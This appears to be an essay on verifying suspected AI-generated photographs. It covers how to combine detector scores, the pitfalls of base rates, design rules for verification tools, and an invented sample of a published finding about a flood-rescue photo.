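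Hive gave the screenshot of the TikTok post 99.5% and Sightengine gave it 99%. Because both tools analysed the same screenshot, the same processing could have misled both. Multiplying the remaining doubts gives a 1 in 20,000 chance that both were wrong, but this assumes that the scores are calibrated and the errors independent. Hive had given the real Netanyahu café video 96.9%, and ImageWhisperer gives no accuracy figure for screenshots.

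The original photograph is much stronger evidence. If the TikTok picture were authentic, the newspaper would have had to remove the second man 16 months before the TikTok post appeared. It is far more likely that someone added him to a published news photograph, and that would still be true if both detectors had returned 5%.

| Claim | Two detector scores | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The picture does not show a real meeting | Supporting evidence | Main evidence |
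| Someone changed a news photograph | Little evidence | Main evidence |
| That person used AI | Main evidence | No evidence |

Lead Stories was right that the picture is fake, but "AI-generated" is less certain than "altered". A person could have added the second man with ordinary software, or an AI tool could have redrawn the entire scene. A more precise opening would be:

> This is an altered version of a news photograph from June 2025 that shows Trump alone. Two detectors gave a screenshot of the altered picture scores of at least 99% for AI-generated content, so the person who made it probably used AI.

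The order matters because readers may apply the same reasoning to the next picture, which may have no known original. In a similar case, the summary of *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) says that AI detection tools "revealed" that the picture was synthetic. Its readers can't tell whether the verdict would still hold if the tools were wrong.

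### What "nearly a quarter" measures

Fact-checkers' own records are one possible source for the missing base rate. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The share has grown quickly. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it did not attempt a rigorous count.

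A picture editor should not use this share as the base rate for photographs that readers send in. Full Fact checks speeches, statistics and written rumours as well as pictures, so its total includes many claims with no picture. The charity also chooses what to check, and it is more likely to choose a suspicious or widely shared picture than an ordinary one.

Suppose readers send a fact-checking organization 1,000 pictures, 30 of them AI-generated. The staff check 24 of those 30, 36 of the other 970, and 40 written claims. AI-generated pictures make up 24% of all checks and 40% of the pictures checked, but only 3% of the pictures submitted.

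ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that 32% of 3,876 fact-checked claims involved AI. ImageWhisperer's *Full Reference* reports that 43.8% of the last 1,000 uploads it counted got a red verdict, including any false positives.

The 40% in the example could be a reasonable base rate for a picture selected the same way, but the editor must then avoid counting the reason for selection twice. If the staff chose a picture because the skin looked waxy, the 40% already reflects some of that suspicion, so an examiner's later report of waxy skin adds less evidence than usual.

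The base rate also affects how often a tool's flags are correct. According to ImageWhisperer, one of its detectors is "usually right" when it flags a picture, because 88.5% of its flags were correct in an internal test. If half the pictures in that test were AI-generated, the flag has a likelihood ratio of about 7.7. With that ratio, only about 19% of flags would be correct in a set of pictures where 3% are AI-generated.

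### Rules for a verification tool

A tool should record the user's inspection before it shows any score, as the Dublin team did with its examiner. ImageWhisperer puts the verdict colour at the top of the report, so a journalist may see a red verdict before looking closely at the picture. The tool could instead ask for the journalist's verdict and lock it before showing its result. Its vision model should also inspect the picture once without the web results.

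The report should then list each source, grouping those that overlap. Detectors that share DINOv2 would appear together, and a chatbot's answer based on Full Fact would appear under Full Fact. The user should be able to see every score that affects the verdict and any advice that contradicts it.

Fact-checkers have to treat "undetermined" as an ordinary result. At a base rate of 25%, the chances of a fake in the Dublin calculation's two disagreements were 59% and 16%, so an editor who requires 95% confidence before calling a picture fake or real would label both undetermined. About a quarter of the last 1,000 uploads to ImageWhisperer got an orange or blue result. ImageWhisperer sensibly advises journalists not to publish a picture with an orange result as either authentic or fake. The report should also say what evidence could settle the question.

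A detector's error rates should come from tests on images like the disputed one, because an overall average can hide large differences. One of the detectors that Dogoulis and colleagues trained on churches separated real churches from generated ones perfectly (an AUC of 1). On human faces from the same type of generator, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the AUCs of nine methods on images from one OpenAI generator ranged from 0.36 to 0.86. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that every detector it tested did much worse on a realistic set of images, often approaching chance. Someone using ImageWhisperer to check a photograph of a state banquet needs its false positive rate on ceremonial photographs more than its overall rate of 5%. If no suitable test exists, the tool should display that fact beside the score.

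Finally, the tool should save the date, version and rules behind each verdict, so that a journalist who reruns an old picture can tell whether the evidence changed or only the software. ImageWhisperer's *Version history* lists 1,177 updates in 14 months. Many are unrelated to detection, but one in March 2026 allowed evidence of a real camera to override certain flags caused by compression, so the same file could have been red before the update and green after it. Some detectors also retrain every night, partly on uploads that the system has classified with high confidence, so an early mistake could become training data.

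### A complete public finding

A published finding should begin with a precise question, because using AI is not the same as deceiving people. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items and found that 18 were only narrowly inaccurate and did not leave people with a substantially false understanding.

In the following example, the newspaper published the underpass photograph and then obtained the evidence it had lacked. All the details are invented, and a real finding would name the detector.

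> **This photograph of a flood rescue is real, but an AI app smoothed it**
>
> Readers asked whether AI generated our picture of a firefighter carrying a child out of the Mill Lane underpass on 28 November 2026. We conclude that a camera recorded this rescue and that AI did not generate the picture or change what happened in it. The woman who took it let us copy the original file and five other frames from her phone, which cover 20 seconds and show the firefighter walking towards her. A bus passenger, who says he does not know her, filmed the same rescue from across the road, and the fire service confirmed the time and the crew. Our examiner judged the published copy real before seeing any detector result, but noted that the water looked unusually smooth. In a blind test, this examiner accepted 46 of 50 real pictures and 11 of 50 generated ones as real. Detector A, version 4.2, scored the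 published copy 97% synthetic on 30 November, and we treat scores above 90% as a flag. In our tests on emergency pictures sent through the same messaging app, this version flagged 24 of 200 real pictures and 70 of 100 generated ones. It scored the woman's original file 8%. Compression or smoothing may explain the difference, but we have not tested them separately. The woman told us that she used an AI app to reduce noise. We compared her original with the published copy and found no change to the people or their actions, but the app blurred the waterline on the wall, so the published copy is not reliable evidence of how deep the water was. Our confidence is high because the original frames and the passenger's video support each other. Without them, we would have called the result undetermined, because our examiner and the detector disagreed. We would review this conclusion if the passenger's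 video turned out to come from the woman, if her phone's records contradicted the file, or if the fire service changed its account. We have kept the files, the examiner's notes and the full detector result, and will record any correction here.

The test results show why the examiner and the detector could not settle the question. The examiner's verdict is about 4.2 times as likely for a real picture as for a generated one, and the detector's flag is about 5.8 times as likely for a generated picture as for a real one. If their errors are independent, the two results together are only about 1.4 times as likely for a generated picture as for a real one. The finding gives the counts instead of these ratios, which belong in an expert's report.

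### Readers who want a plain verdict

Editors may object that readers want to know whether a picture is fake, not how a detector performed on 200 other photographs. That is understandable, since many readers depend on someone else's verdict. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Full Fact in which only 3% of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Few readers will open a page of methods, just as few Instagram users tap the AI label.

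The sample finding states its verdict in the headline and puts the details below, for readers who doubt it and journalists who want to repeat the checks. Many people read only the headline, so it has to include any qualification that changes the answer. "Real, but an AI app smoothed it" is a few words longer than "real", but it prepares readers in case someone else discovers that AI processed the file.

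A plain verdict is harder to give when the evidence conflicts. "We could not establish whether AI made this picture" is clear but will disappoint people, and someone who wants to dismiss a real picture could exploit it, as with the liar's dividend. The newspaper can limit that damage by stating what it does know, for example that the fire service confirms a rescue at that place and time. Calling the picture "fake" to satisfy readers would make a real picture even easier to dismiss, and chatbots that rely on fact-checks could repeat the mistake to people who never saw the article.
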